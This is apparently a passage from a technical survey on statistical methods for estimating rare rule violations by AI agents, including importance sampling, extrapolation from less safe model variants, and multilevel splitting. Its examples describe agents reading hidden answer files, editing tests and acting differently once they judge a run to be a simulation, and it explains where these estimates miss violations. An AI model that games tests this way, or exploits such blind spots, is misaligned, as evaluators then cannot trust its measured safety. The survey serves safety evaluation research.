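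Suppose the original model violates in 0.01% of runs and the proposal model in 20%, and the alteration makes every violating run exactly 2,000 times more likely. Each violating run then has a weight of 1/2,000. In 1,000 runs of the proposal model, about 200 contain a violation, and dividing their total weight of 0.1 by 1,000 gives an estimate of 0.01%. Its relative standard error is 6.3%. Direct sampling would need 2.5 million runs for the same precision.

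Real proposal models make some violating runs much more likely and others hardly at all. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, show how this affects the error. If r is the violation rate of the proposal model and v is the standard deviation of the weights among violating runs, divided by their mean, then

(relative standard error)² = (1 − r + v²) / (rN)

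In the example, all the weights are equal, so v = 0. If v were 2, the relative standard error would rise from 6.3% to 15.5%. A good proposal model therefore violates often and in the same variety of ways as the original. A proposal model that violates in every run, but always in the same way, can give a very poor estimate.

### Why tool outputs drop out of the weights

An agent's run alternates between what the model writes (a₁, a₂, …) and what the environment returns (o₁, o₂, …), such as the contents of a file or an error message. If h₁, h₂, … stand for everything that came before each step, and e is the probability of the environment's response, the probability of the run is

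p(run) = p(a₁ | h₁) · e(o₁ | h₁, a₁) · p(a₂ | h₂) · e(o₂ | h₂, a₂) · …

The formula for q(run) contains the same factors e, so they cancel when one is divided by the other:

w = [p(a₁ | h₁) / q(a₁ | h₁)] · [p(a₂ | h₂) / q(a₂ | h₂)] · …

The evaluator needs the probabilities of only the model's own tokens, including any hidden reasoning, and not those of web pages or error messages. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for conversations with a simulated user but does not test it.

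This makes agent runs shorter than they look. In SWE-Marathon, the model itself wrote only about 136,000 of the tokens in an average run.

The factors cancel only if the environment responds the same way to both models after the same history. A time limit breaks this condition if the proposal model is slower. So does anything that carries over between runs, such as the accounts and files that later agents reused in AISI's July incident. A proposal model that violates more often would leave more of these behind, so its later runs would start in a different environment from the original model's. The estimate also misses some of the original model's violating runs if the proposal model's sampling settings discard unlikely tokens, as many defaults do, because the proposal model then cannot produce those runs.

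### Effective sample size

When a few runs have much larger weights than the rest, they determine most of the estimate. The effective sample size measures this:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

Four runs with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. If one weight is ten times each of the others, the effective sample size falls to 1.6. For a violation rate, the weights of the violating runs matter most. When the proposal model's violation rate is fairly low, the relative standard error is about one divided by the square root of the violating runs' effective sample size. That effective sample size therefore plays the same role as the number of violations in direct sampling. In the example with v = 2, the 200 violating runs give about the same precision as 40 violations from direct sampling.

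Long runs make the weights more uneven, because a run's weight is a product with one factor for every token the model wrote. Suppose each of L tokens adds a variance of σ² to the logarithm of the weight, and the total is roughly normally distributed. The average weight under the proposal model has to be 1, which fixes the mean of the logarithm at −Lσ²/2. The average squared weight is then exp(Lσ²), and the share of the sample that remains effective is about

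effective sample size / N ≈ exp(−Lσ²)

The table uses σ² = 0.001, which means that the alteration changes the probability of a typical token by only about 3%.

| Tokens written by the model | Share of the sample that remains effective |
|---|---|
| 50 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% |
| 100,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

To keep 37% of the sample in a 136,000-token run, the alteration could change a typical token's probability by only about 0.3%.

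This calculation is a heuristic. The ratios of neighbouring tokens are correlated, their logarithms may not be normally distributed, and the calculation covers all runs, while the estimate depends on those with a violation. It also assumes that the alteration affects every token equally. If the proposal model differed from the original at only 20 tokens, with a log-ratio variance of 0.05 at each, the effective sample size would be 37% of the number of runs, regardless of their length.

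An ideal proposal model would therefore differ from the original only where the agent decides whether to break a rule. But evaluators rarely know where that decision happens, since exploits can begin at very different steps, as they did in SWE-Marathon. Splitting methods avoid this problem because they restart the unaltered model from intermediate states, so they need no importance weights.

Long runs also magnify small errors in the probabilities. If rounding shifted every token's log-probability by 0.00001 in the same direction, the weight would change by a factor of 2.7 over 100,000 tokens.

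### Steered models at rates near one in ten thousand

Angell and colleagues estimated how often a chat model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. To build a proposal model, they compared the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests. The average difference gives a direction associated with refusing, and they partly removed that direction while the model wrote its answer. This technique is called activation steering. Stronger steering makes harmful answers more common but also makes the weights more uneven, so they added two ways of staying close to the original model:

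- **Mixing** averages the next-token probabilities of the steered model and the original.
- **Switching** lets the steered model write the first tokens and the original model write the rest. After the switch, every ratio p/q is 1, so the rest of the answer has no effect on the weight.

They chose the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point from a pilot sample of answers, generated with random settings for 10% of the requests. After weighting each harmful answer by its importance weight, they picked the settings that made the weighted answers most probable. They then used these settings for all the requests.

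The main test used 313 harmful requests and five small open models. For reference, Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 answers to each request directly from each model. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always picked the most likely token, but it answered 74.0% harmfully at least once in 10,000 attempts.

Estimates from importance sampling with 1,000 answers per request generally agreed with those from the 10,000 direct answers. A second test measured how often two of the models flattered the user or made up facts in response to leading but harmless questions, with 20 questions for each behaviour. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behaviour. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and that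 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁴.

The reference values are too rough to confirm accuracy at 10⁻⁴ (0.01%) for any single request. At that rate, 10,000 direct answers contain one harmful answer on average, and a count of exactly one gives a 95% interval of 0.0003% to 0.056%. The comparison also leaves out requests with no harmful answer in the reference sample, so the lowest remaining reference values tend to be too high. At a rate of 0.1%, ten harmful answers give an interval of 0.05% to 0.18%, so agreement is stronger evidence that an estimate is accurate. Some estimates are far lower, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to the model Phi-4. In that case, 10,000 direct answers can't show whether the estimate is right or the steered model missed the usual way Phi-4 fails.

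### Iterative Unalignment at rates down to one in a billion

Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing events whose probability they could calculate precisely. Most of their 319 events are the appearance of a particular token somewhere in the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens. They used GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion.

To get the reference value for a token, the model wrote many outputs normally, and the probabilities it gave the token at each step were added up until the token first appeared or the output ended. The reference value is the average of these sums. If the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ at each of ten steps, the output contributes 10⁻⁹ to the average even though the token never appears. With 1,024,000 outputs, the relative standard error was 0.74% for an event with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹. Counting appearances would take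 about 10¹¹ outputs to reach a relative standard error of even 10% at a probability of 10⁻⁹. The methods under test couldn't use these probabilities and received only a yes or no for each output.

Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains the proposal model by changing the original's weights in small steps. Each step increases the difference between a score, which rises as the event gets closer, and a penalty for departing from the original model. For these events, the score is the log-probability of the target token, averaged over all positions. If the effective sample size falls below a target, the penalty becomes stronger. Training needs no examples of the event, which helps when none have been observed. After training, Yang and colleagues draw fresh outputs from the proposal model and weight them as usual.

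The main measure was how many samples a method needs for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth. For an event with probability p, direct sampling needs about 3/p samples, because with fewer, more than 5% of the estimates would be zero. For ten events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ and outputs of 50 tokens, direct sampling needed about 92 million samples on average and Iterative Unalignment about 1,100. Training the proposal model took another 38,400 outputs. Including training, Iterative Unalignment took about 37 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 25 days for direct sampling, making it about 950 times faster. In this range of probabilities, it stayed more than 800 times faster for all three output lengths and at every level of precision shown.

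The gains were smaller on Gemma-2, which needed about four times as many samples as GPT-2 for ten-token outputs. The gains were also much smaller for events that require several tokens, as the table shows for GPT-2 with ten-token outputs. The last column accounts for training, and a figure below 1 means direct sampling was more efficient.

| Event | Probability | Samples, direct | Samples, Iterative Unalignment | Gain in computing time |
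|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was" and "and", in any order | 0.66% | 455 | 256 | 0.007 |
| "the", then "was", then "people" | 0.010% | 28,999 | 256 | 0.4 |
| "the", "was" and "connect", in any order | 0.00037% | 804,821 | 4,096 | 11 |
| "the", then "was", then "connect" | 0.00013% | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |

At a probability of 0.01%, training the proposal model used more resources than it saved, and the same could easily be true for agents. If a proposal model for an agent also needed 38,400 training runs, and each cost the $19 that Zhao and colleagues paid on average, training would cost about $730,000. That is more than the $570,000 needed to establish an upper bound of 0.01% by direct sampling.

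Using this method on agents would also require a suitable score for training the proposal model. Yang and colleagues suggest basing the score on an event that has to happen before the violation. For example, if the violation is gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, the score could be the probability of a delete command. In a small test, they found that a proposal model trained for one token was still useful for events that also required other tokens, although the error grew. A score that ignores some ways of violating is more dangerous, because training may make those violations rarer in the proposal model than in the original.

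### Extending a trend from a less safe model

Extrapolation doesn't require weights. Logit Path Extrapolation, which Reichherzer and colleagues credit to Pernice and Aranguri, blends the original model with a less safe variant and measures how the violation rate changes with the blend. At every step, both models compute their logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. The next token then comes from

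blended logits = s · (original logits) + (1 − s) · (less safe logits)

where s = 1 gives the original model and s = 0 the variant.

The developers tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a variant with the refusal direction removed. They found that once the rate of harmful answers is below about 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as s increases. An evaluator can therefore measure the rate at several values of s where harmful answers are common, fit a line to the logarithms, and extend it to s = 1. If the rate is 30% at s = 0.4 and 3% at s = 0.6, it falls tenfold for every 0.2 increase in s, so the estimate for the original model is 0.03%.

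The method needed up to 30 times fewer samples than direct sampling to rank requests by risk. The test took harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100 and divided them by whether it complied at least once in 100,000 attempts. The measure of success was the chance that a method scored a random request from the riskier group above a random one from the other group. A method could rank requests perfectly even if all its estimated rates were ten times too high, so the 30-fold reduction may not apply to an evaluator who needs the rate itself.

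Importance sampling did worse than extrapolation in the same test, but its samples came directly from the less safe variant, without the mixing, switching and tuning that Angell and colleagues use to keep the weights even. So the test doesn't show that extrapolation is better than importance sampling with a well-tuned proposal model.

### Rate and slope from one batch

Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), the method of Reichherzer and colleagues, needs labelled samples from only one altered model. It compares a model before and after fine-tuning that was meant to make a failure rarer. For each possible next token u, it computes

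log p_α(u) = log p_before(u) + α · [log p_before(u) − log p_after(u)] + constant

Setting α = −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and α = 0 gives the model before fine-tuning. Positive values of α change the model in the direction opposite to fine-tuning, so the failure becomes more common than it was before fine-tuning.

In the task described at the start, where Qwen3-8B compares two secret tokens, 124 of 1,024 completions failed at α = 4.5, a rate of 12.1%. To extend a line from this point, ALE also needs its slope, which it obtains from the same 124 failures. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing completions. The slope of its logarithm is therefore the average, over failing completions, of how fast the logarithm of each one's probability rises with α. Reichherzer and colleagues call this quantity the score of a completion, and both models' token probabilities are enough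 to calculate it. The estimated rate at any other α is then

rate(α) = 12.1% · exp[(α − 4.5) · slope]

With an illustrative slope of 1.5, the estimated failure rate is 0.014% before fine-tuning (α = 0) and 0.0032% after it (α = −1). The estimates are sensitive to the slope. A slope of 1.4 would give 0.022% and 0.0055%.

On this line, the rate before fine-tuning is exp(slope) times the rate after it. ALE gives an estimate only when the slope is positive, so the fine-tuned model always has the lower estimated rate. An evaluator who uses ALE to check whether the fine-tuning worked is therefore relying entirely on the slope at α = 4.5, far from both the original and the fine-tuned model.

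ALE chooses α using unlabelled samples. It measures how far the altered model's outputs have moved from those of the model before fine-tuning, and looks for the largest α at which the failure rate should still be rising steadily. This saves labels but few samples. For 29 estimates on short expressions, ALE used 14,300 labelled completions, or 50,200 including unlabelled ones, while importance sampling with a tuned proposal model used 56,100 labelled completions. For agents, the run usually costs more than the label, so most of this advantage would disappear. The tuned importance sampling was also slightly more accurate on these expressions. Its estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.19, compared with 1.36 for ALE.

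Across short expressions and whole functions, 37 of ALE's 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the reference values. On the short expressions, ALE's typical error was a factor of 1.35, compared with 2.11 for a line fitted to four values of α, as in Logit Path Extrapolation, with a similar number of labels. The reference values are direct counts from up to 200,000 completions each. A count of five failures, the minimum for inclusion, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from a third of the observed rate to 2.3 times as high. Because Reichherzer and colleagues excluded cases with fewer failures, the 37 out of 41 applies to rates that direct sampling could still measure, down to a few in 100,000.

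### Violations that the altered model rarely produces

An altered model can violate often and still rarely commit some of the violations that the original does. Suppose the original agent reads a hidden answer file in 0.006% of runs and edits the tests in 0.004%, for a total of 0.01%. The proposal model reads the answer file in 20% of runs but edits the tests no more often than the original. The estimate is still correct on average, but in 500 runs there is a 98% chance that the proposal model never edits the tests, which gives an estimate of about 0.006%. In the other 2% of cases, a run with edited tests enters the estimate with a weight of 1 and raises it to about 0.2%, which is 20 times too high.

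The effective sample size can't show whether violations are missing from the sample. In the usual case, about 100 runs contain a violation and all have the same weight, so the effective sample size looks perfect either way. Yang and colleagues make the same point about their own training procedure.

This happened in one of Reichherzer and colleagues' tests, which asked the model for a function to convert a YAML file to JSON. Fine-tuning had taught the model to use a safe file loader, so reversing the fine-tuning mostly brought back the unsafe one. But direct sampling from two fine-tuned versions found 5 failures in 50,000 completions and 8 in 100,000, and all of them used the safe loader but mishandled an error. Two importance sampling estimates were 0.4 and 11 times the direct count for the first version, and about 0.04 and 0.06 times for the second.

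On another task, none of the failing programs in the reference sample appeared among the altered model's failures, and importance sampling gave rates more than 60 times too low. ALE's line gave 1.3 times the direct count. On the file conversion task, its estimates were 0.9 times the direct count for the first version and 0.12 times for the second. The first estimate may be close partly by luck, since the line mostly followed the frequency of a failure that the fine-tuned model no longer produced.

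Drawing some of the runs from the original model limits how large the weights can get. If the evaluator uses the original model for 10% of runs and the proposal model for the rest, a run's weight is p/(0.1p + 0.9q), where p and q are the run's probabilities under the original and proposal models. This weight cannot exceed 10. The evaluator has to choose one model for the whole run, because mixing the probabilities at every token, as Angell and colleagues do, limits each token's ratio but lets the product of the ratios grow with the run's length.

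Even so, importance sampling can't guarantee an upper bound that covers every kind of violation. Only about 50 of 500 runs with this mixture come from the original model. If the proposal model never produces a certain kind of violation, only those 50 runs could reveal it, and if none does, its rate could still be as high as 5.8%. An estimate of 0.006% from the same 500 runs covers only the violations that the proposal model can produce. An evaluator can reduce this risk by using several proposal models altered in different ways, but can't tell from their runs alone whether a kind of violation is still missing.

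### When the trend bends

The straight line used for extrapolation is an observed regularity, and there are good reasons for it to bend in either direction. If a failure depends on a single choice between two tokens, the log odds of failure change linearly with α. The log of the failure rate is also nearly linear when the rate is low, but it levels off as the rate approaches 100%. A slope measured where failures are common is therefore too shallow. In the example with a rate of 12.1% and a slope of 1.5, the true rates would be 0.0064% before fine-tuning and 0.0012% after it, and the line's estimates would be 2.2 and 2.7 times too high.

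The error grows quickly as failures become more common. On one function-writing task, 698 of 1,024 completions failed at the chosen α, and the line would have overestimated the two rates by factors of 10.8 and 71. ALE now gives no estimate if more than half of the completions fail, but Reichherzer and colleagues added this rule after drawing the reference sample for that task. They also tested raising α by 1, and only 6 of 35 estimates stayed within a factor of three.

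The line bends the other way if there are several kinds of violation. Suppose one kind follows the line in the example and falls from 12.1% to 0.014% at α = 0, while another has a rate of 0.1% at every α. The second kind would appear about once in the 1,024 labelled completions and hardly affect the slope. But it would account for most of the violations in the original model, whose true rate of 0.114% is eight times the estimate. Underestimating the rate is the more dangerous error for a safety claim.

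Reichherzer and colleagues give a formula that estimates the curvature at the chosen α from the same failures. The curvature is positive when the failures' scores differ a lot, as they do with several kinds of violation, and negative when the rate is levelling off. The formula can reveal a bend that has already begun at that α, but not one that begins closer to the original model, where the evaluator has no data.

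### Applying the methods to agents

All four methods need more access than outside evaluators usually have.

| Method | Altered model | Access needed | Outputs tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Steered version | Internal activations, token probabilities | Single answers |
| Iterative Unalignment | Retrained version | Weights | 10 to 50 tokens |
| Logit Path Extrapolation | Less safe variant | Logits of both models at every step | Single answers |
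| ALE | Model before or after fine-tuning | Full token probabilities of both models | Code of at most 256 tokens |

An outside evaluator testing a commercial model usually receives its text, at best with the probabilities of a few likely tokens, and often without its hidden reasoning. That isn't enough to calculate a weight or blend two models. Developers have the access needed for both, and often also have earlier or less restricted versions of the same model. They could do the calculations for an outside evaluator, just as OpenAI ran METR's classifier on o3's hidden reasoning. The evaluator would then have to trust the results or find a way to check them.

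Importance sampling's weights are uneven for long runs. ALE doesn't need weights for its line, but the line's slope also becomes less certain as runs get longer. A run's score is a sum over tokens, so if the tokens contribute independently, its standard deviation grows with the square root of the run's length. If runs were 100 times as long, the slope's error would be ten times as large for the same number of violations. ALE's way of choosing α may also work less well, because most of the difference between the two models' outputs in a long run could be unrelated to violations. Reichherzer and colleagues acknowledge that longer completions can distort this step.

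Logit Path Extrapolation seems the easiest to try on agents. The evaluator only has to run the blended agent at several values of s and count violations, so uneven weights are not a problem and the environment doesn't have to respond the same way to every blend. Its developers suggest using it on whole evaluations, including multi-turn conversations, but they tested it only on single answers. Agents may not follow the same straight line, because a small change in the blend can alter hundreds of decisions in a run.

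A developer could test this method on a violation with a rate of about 1%, which direct sampling can still measure. About 1,100 runs of the original agent would give a reference value with a relative standard error of 30% and cost about $21,000 at $19 per run. The developer could then fit a line to blends with violation rates between 10% and 50%, extend it to the original agent, and compare the result with the reference value. A clear miss would be a good reason not to rely on the method at rates like 0.001%. A match would not prove that it works at those rates, because other kinds of violation may dominate there.

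## Estimating the rate stage by stage from intermediate states

Multilevel splitting collects violations faster without altering the model, so the evaluator doesn't need the model's token probabilities. The evaluator divides the path to a violation into stages, saves the state of each run that reaches a stage, and starts new runs from the saved states. Runs reach each stage from the one before often enough to measure, and multiplying these stage probabilities gives the violation rate. The idea dates from 1951. In the tests described below, staged estimates for agents covered only task success, and those for unwanted behaviour covered only short texts.

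### Three stages of 10%

Suppose an agent can cheat only by listing the grader's directory, then opening the answer file, and then copying the answers. The violation rate is

P(lists directory) · P(opens file, once it has listed the directory) · P(copies answers, once it has opened the file)

If each of the three probabilities is 10%, the rate is 0.1%. The evaluator starts 300 runs from the beginning, and about 30 of them list the directory. The evaluator saves these 30 states and starts 300 new runs from them, with fresh seeds. About 30 of those runs open the file, and 300 more runs from those 30 states produce about 30 violations.

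With n starts and a stage probability of q, the squared relative standard error of one stage is (1 − q)/(qn), which is 0.9/30 = 0.03 for n = 300 and q = 0.1. If the errors of the three stages are independent, their squared relative standard errors add up to about 0.09, so the relative standard error of the final estimate is about 30%. Sampling 900 full runs directly would give a relative standard error of about 105% and a 41% chance of seeing no violations. Direct sampling would need about 11,000 runs to bring the relative standard error down to 30%.

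The advantage grows quickly as violations get rarer. A rate of one in a million can be split into six stages of 10% each. With 300 starts per stage (1,800 in total), the relative standard error is about 44%. Direct sampling would need about five million runs to match that. Restarted runs are also shorter than full ones, though the saving is modest. If the model rereads the whole conversation at every step, a run restarted halfway still costs about three quarters as much as a full run, before discounts for repeated input.

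Splitting also tightens the upper bound when the last stage produces no violations. Suppose the first two stages each have 30 successes in 300 starts and the last has none in 300. If each stage gets a third of the permitted 5% error, the exact upper bounds are 14.5%, 14.5% and 1.4%, and their product is about 0.03%. The bound from 900 full runs with no violations is 0.33%.

These figures hold only if every route to the violation passes through the stages in order. If the agent also finds the answers through a text search in 0.05% of runs, without ever listing the directory, the true rate is 0.15% but the estimate is still 0.1%.

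The restarted states must also occur in the same proportions as in full runs. Suppose that in 90% of the runs that list the directory, the listing is routine and the agent has a 2% chance of then opening the file. In the other 10%, the agent is looking for a shortcut and has an 82% chance. The average probability across these runs is 10%. If the evaluator instead writes one starting state by hand, containing a routine listing, the measured probability will be 2%, and the estimated violation rate will be at most a fifth of the true rate.

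### The milestone methods of 2024

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used staged estimates to gauge how likely an agent was to complete dangerous tasks that it hardly ever completed in full. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues describe and test two methods from that work in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024).

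The milestone method divides a task into ordered subtasks. The evaluator starts the agent at each subtask as if it had already completed the earlier ones, then multiplies the success rates to estimate the success rate on the whole task. For the earlier subtasks, Phuong and colleagues used human-written solutions, while Højmark and colleagues sampled from the agent's own successful attempts.

The expert best-of-N method is for tasks that the agent can't complete even with milestones. At each step the model writes several possible actions, and software ranks them by the model's own probability. A human expert then picks the first one that would make progress. If the expert picks number i, the estimated success probability is multiplied by

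1 / [i(i + 1)]

This factor is 1/2 even when the first action is right. An agent that always chose correctly over ten steps would therefore get an estimate of 1 in 1,024. Højmark and colleagues trace the error to this factor, which is not the ratio of probabilities that importance sampling requires.

They tested both methods on ten tasks, mostly from GAIA, using GPT-4o and, for easier tasks, GPT-3.5-turbo. Each task had 100 full runs for comparison and 100 starts per milestone. When a full run counted as a success only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer in the prescribed order, the directly measured rate fell outside the milestone method's 97.5% interval on one task. When only the final answer counted, it fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the milestone estimates were consistently too low because the agents were solving tasks by routes that the milestones left out.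 The expert method's estimates were also too low and had little relation to the actual success rates.

The test covers only fairly common events, because 100 full runs can't check a rate much below 1%.

Højmark and colleagues also proved that the milestone method has no more variance than direct sampling, but they compared N starts at every milestone with N full runs. If both methods get the same total number of starts, using two equally likely stages gives a more precise estimate than direct sampling only when the overall rate is below one in nine.

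Later work on milestones has examined what can be concluded when the agent fails at every one, and how to design splitting methods in which badly chosen stages make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

### What a record without successes certifies

In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) analyse "clean sheets", evaluation records in which the agent fails every test at every milestone. Under their assumptions, a clean sheet is much stronger evidence than the same number of clean full runs.

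Take a record from Phuong and colleagues, in which two Gemini 1.0 models each failed ten tests at each of four milestones. If the agent passes milestone i with probability pᵢ, the probability of this record is

(1 − p₁)¹⁰ · (1 − p₂)¹⁰ · (1 − p₃)¹⁰ · (1 − p₄)¹⁰

At 97.5% confidence, the evaluator rules out any combination that makes the record less than 2.5% likely. Among the remaining combinations, the product p₁p₂p₃p₄ is largest when all four are equal, at 8.8% each. The upper bound on completing the whole chain in one try is therefore 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%. Forty clean full runs give a bound of 8.8%, and reaching 0.006% would take about 61,000 of them. (Phuong and colleagues reported a Bayesian bound of one in 2,700, or 0.037%, from the same record. It is higher because it averages over a uniform prior for each milestone.)

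But a deployed agent may get many tries, and the risk then depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues count each try at a single milestone as one attempt. Under full reset, any failure sends the agent back to the beginning. Under full retention, the agent keeps every milestone it has passed. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the agent gets 100 attempts in total to pass four milestones, its chance of finishing is about one in ten billion under full reset and about four in a million under full retention.

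Between these extremes, save points divide the k milestones into a segments, and a failure erases only the progress within the current segment. To finish, the agent needs an unbroken series of successes through each segment. Counting the places where these series could fall among B attempts gives the main bound:

P(finishing within B attempts) ≤ C(B − k + a, a) · p₁ · p₂ · … · pₖ

where C(n, r) again counts the ways to choose r items from n. With full reset there is one segment, and the first factor is B − k + 1. With full retention every milestone is its own segment, and the factor is C(B, k).

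With ten failures recorded at each of four milestones, the bound on the chance of finishing stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts under full reset. A computer-assisted proof extends this to 185 attempts. Under full retention, the limit is only ten attempts. AISI's July incident was closer to full retention, because later agents used accounts and files that earlier ones had left behind.

The number of clean tests needed also depends on the reset rule. To keep the risk over a million attempts below 0.01% with four milestones, an evaluator needs about 1,200 clean tests under full reset and 16 million under full retention. When the risk is small and the campaign is long, a campaign ten times as long requires about 1.8 times as many tests under full reset, 3.2 times as many with a save point halfway, and 10 times as many under full retention. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that no valid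 method could do substantially better in this limit.

They also show which milestones need the most tests. If each milestone has a 1% success probability, a segment of one milestone takes about 100 attempts and a segment of three takes about a million. An agent with 10,000 attempts will almost certainly get through the short segment, so testing it adds little. Nearly all the tests should be split equally among the long segment's three milestones.

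### The transport assumption

The bound applies to deployment only if the success probabilities measured from prepared states are at least as high as those from the states the agent reaches by itself, whatever happened earlier. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and the tests do not check it. The bound also requires that the agent can't skip a milestone or take another route, a condition that failed in Højmark and colleagues' experiments.

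A single hidden cause can break the transport assumption. Suppose that in 0.1% of runs the agent concludes before its first action that everything is a simulation and then passes all four milestones, while in the other runs it passes none. The true rate is then 0.1%. Separate tests of the milestones from prepared states would each succeed with probability 0.1%, and multiplying these probabilities gives an estimate of one in a trillion. Without a limit on this kind of dependence, 40 milestone tests are no better than 40 full runs, a result that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues take from earlier work on testing system components.

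This dependence is plausible for agents. In the Wordle experiments described earlier, an agent that had cheated once almost always cheated again. Splitting from the agent's own saved states accounts for this dependence better than starting from prepared states, because the saved conversation usually contains whatever led the agent to the first stage. An evaluator could partly check the transport assumption at early milestones by comparing success from prepared states with success from states the agent reached unaided. This check isn't possible at late milestones that the agent never reaches unaided.

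### Weighted ensembles

Weighted ensemble sampling, which Højmark and colleagues had suggested for agents, allows violations to follow different routes. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method from physical simulations. It starts with many partial outputs of equal weight and pauses them after a fixed number of tokens. It then groups them by a progress score, any measure of how close an output seems to the event. Promising groups get more copies and crowded groups get fewer, but each group keeps its total weight. The original model then continues every copy until the next pause.

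Suppose 100 partial outputs each have a weight of 1%, and two of them look promising. The method makes 50 copies of these two, each with a weight of 0.04%, and keeps 50 outputs from the other 98, each with a weight of 1.96%. If ten of the promising copies end in a violation and no other output does, the estimate is 10 × 0.04%, or 0.4%.

The estimate is correct on average with any progress score, because even unpromising groups keep their weight. A poor score makes the estimate less precise. If a group mixes outputs with very different chances of a violation, the method may copy those unlikely to lead to one and drop the one most likely to.

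The rarest event that Liu and colleagues report in detail was a toxic story from TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. Its reference probability was 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. They used 14,336 samples per estimate and repeated each method many times. The table gives means and standard deviations in units of 10⁻⁵. The direct sampling row is calculated from the binomial formula.

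| Method | Mean estimate | Standard deviation of one estimate | Estimates of exactly zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 1.24 | 2.9 | 84% |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | 1.67 | 3.7 | 10.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.0 | 91.2% |
| Weighted ensemble, toxicity score | 1.86 | 4.8 | 5.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, model's activations, then toxicity score | 1.29 | 2.0 | 2.9% |

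The best version almost never gave an estimate of zero, but direct sampling needed only about 2.2 times as many samples to reach the same precision. The standard deviation of a single estimate was still 1.6 times the true value, so most estimates were probably well below the true value and a few were far above it. With the toxicity score alone, the method was less precise than direct sampling, because the opening of a story rarely shows whether it will turn toxic. The model's internal activations were more informative that early in the story.

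Liu and colleagues report relative errors of 1% to 4% for the better versions of their method, but these are errors in the average over all repetitions. The reference probability, based on about 13 toxic stories in a million samples, could also be off by nearly a factor of two.

On jailbreak prompts given to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples and five repetitions, weighted ensembles were more precise than direct sampling only for the rarest behaviour, which had a reference rate of 0.25%. Their estimates of that rate had a standard deviation of 0.07 percentage points, compared with a calculated 0.16 for direct sampling. They were no more precise at rates of 2.6% and 3.8%.

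An evaluator can also reuse the same samples after changing the definition of a violation. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, making the event almost seven times as common, the estimates from three of their four weighted ensemble versions were within about 2% of the new reference value. Importance sampling aimed at the original event underestimated it by 58%. Reusing samples this way would be useful for agents, since evaluators often disagree about borderline violations such as failed attempts.

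### Splitting activations and regrowing text

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to a model's internal activations instead of its text, to estimate how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice. The progress score is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit. At each stage, the method drops the activations with the lowest scores and copies the rest. It then moves the copies slightly to spread them out, while keeping their scores above that stage's threshold and keeping them typical of a distribution fitted to real activations.

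Parulekar and Liu tested splitting on models with one, two and four layers, for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The reference values came from 4.3 billion random inputs, so an event with probability 10⁻⁹ occurred only about four times. Importance sampling over input texts often gave zero for the rarest tokens, but splitting mostly did not. However, the fitted distribution can be wrong in its tails, which led to estimates far below the true value on some inputs. An older method that tends to overestimate did better when they penalised underestimates heavily, as an evaluator of dangerous behaviour might.

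The method would be hard to use on an agent because it fits a distribution to one activation vector. An agent's violation usually depends on many tokens and tool outputs, and the distribution can't describe how a tool such as a file system responds.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use Markov chain sampling, a related method that also restarts from partial outputs. They cut a finished text partway through, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result using a rule that favours extreme texts. They repeat this with stronger and weaker versions of the rule, then combine the results to estimate the model's original probabilities. The basic method needs only the model's outputs, so it would suit outside evaluators.

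Their model was even smaller, TinyStories-8M, and each text had 100 new tokens. They measured how hard the texts were to read and how probable they were under the model. For each property, they generated about 400 million tokens and estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling did with the same number of tokens. Estimates in the furthest tails were still unreliable, since doubling the number of steps changed some of them by nearly their full value.

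The 400 million tokens correspond to about eight million regrown endings, each half a text long on average. If an agent needed as many, each at half of SpecBench's $19 average cost per run, they would cost about $76 million. Dorman and colleagues also caution that when a property is zero for almost every text, the sampling needs a smoother substitute to guide it. Most violations are properties of that kind.

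### Restarting an agent from a saved state

Restarting an agent partway through a run requires restoring the files, programs and accounts it was using, as well as its tokens. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for coding agents on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They measured the chance of success from intermediate steps to find where failed runs had gone wrong. The same procedure could measure the chance of a violation.

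They rebuilt each state by starting a fresh container, an isolated copy of the computing environment, and rerunning the recorded commands. After every step, they compared the output and the changed files with the original run. They saved the container as an image at regular intervals. They gave each restarted agent the recorded conversation, the remaining step budget and a new seed.

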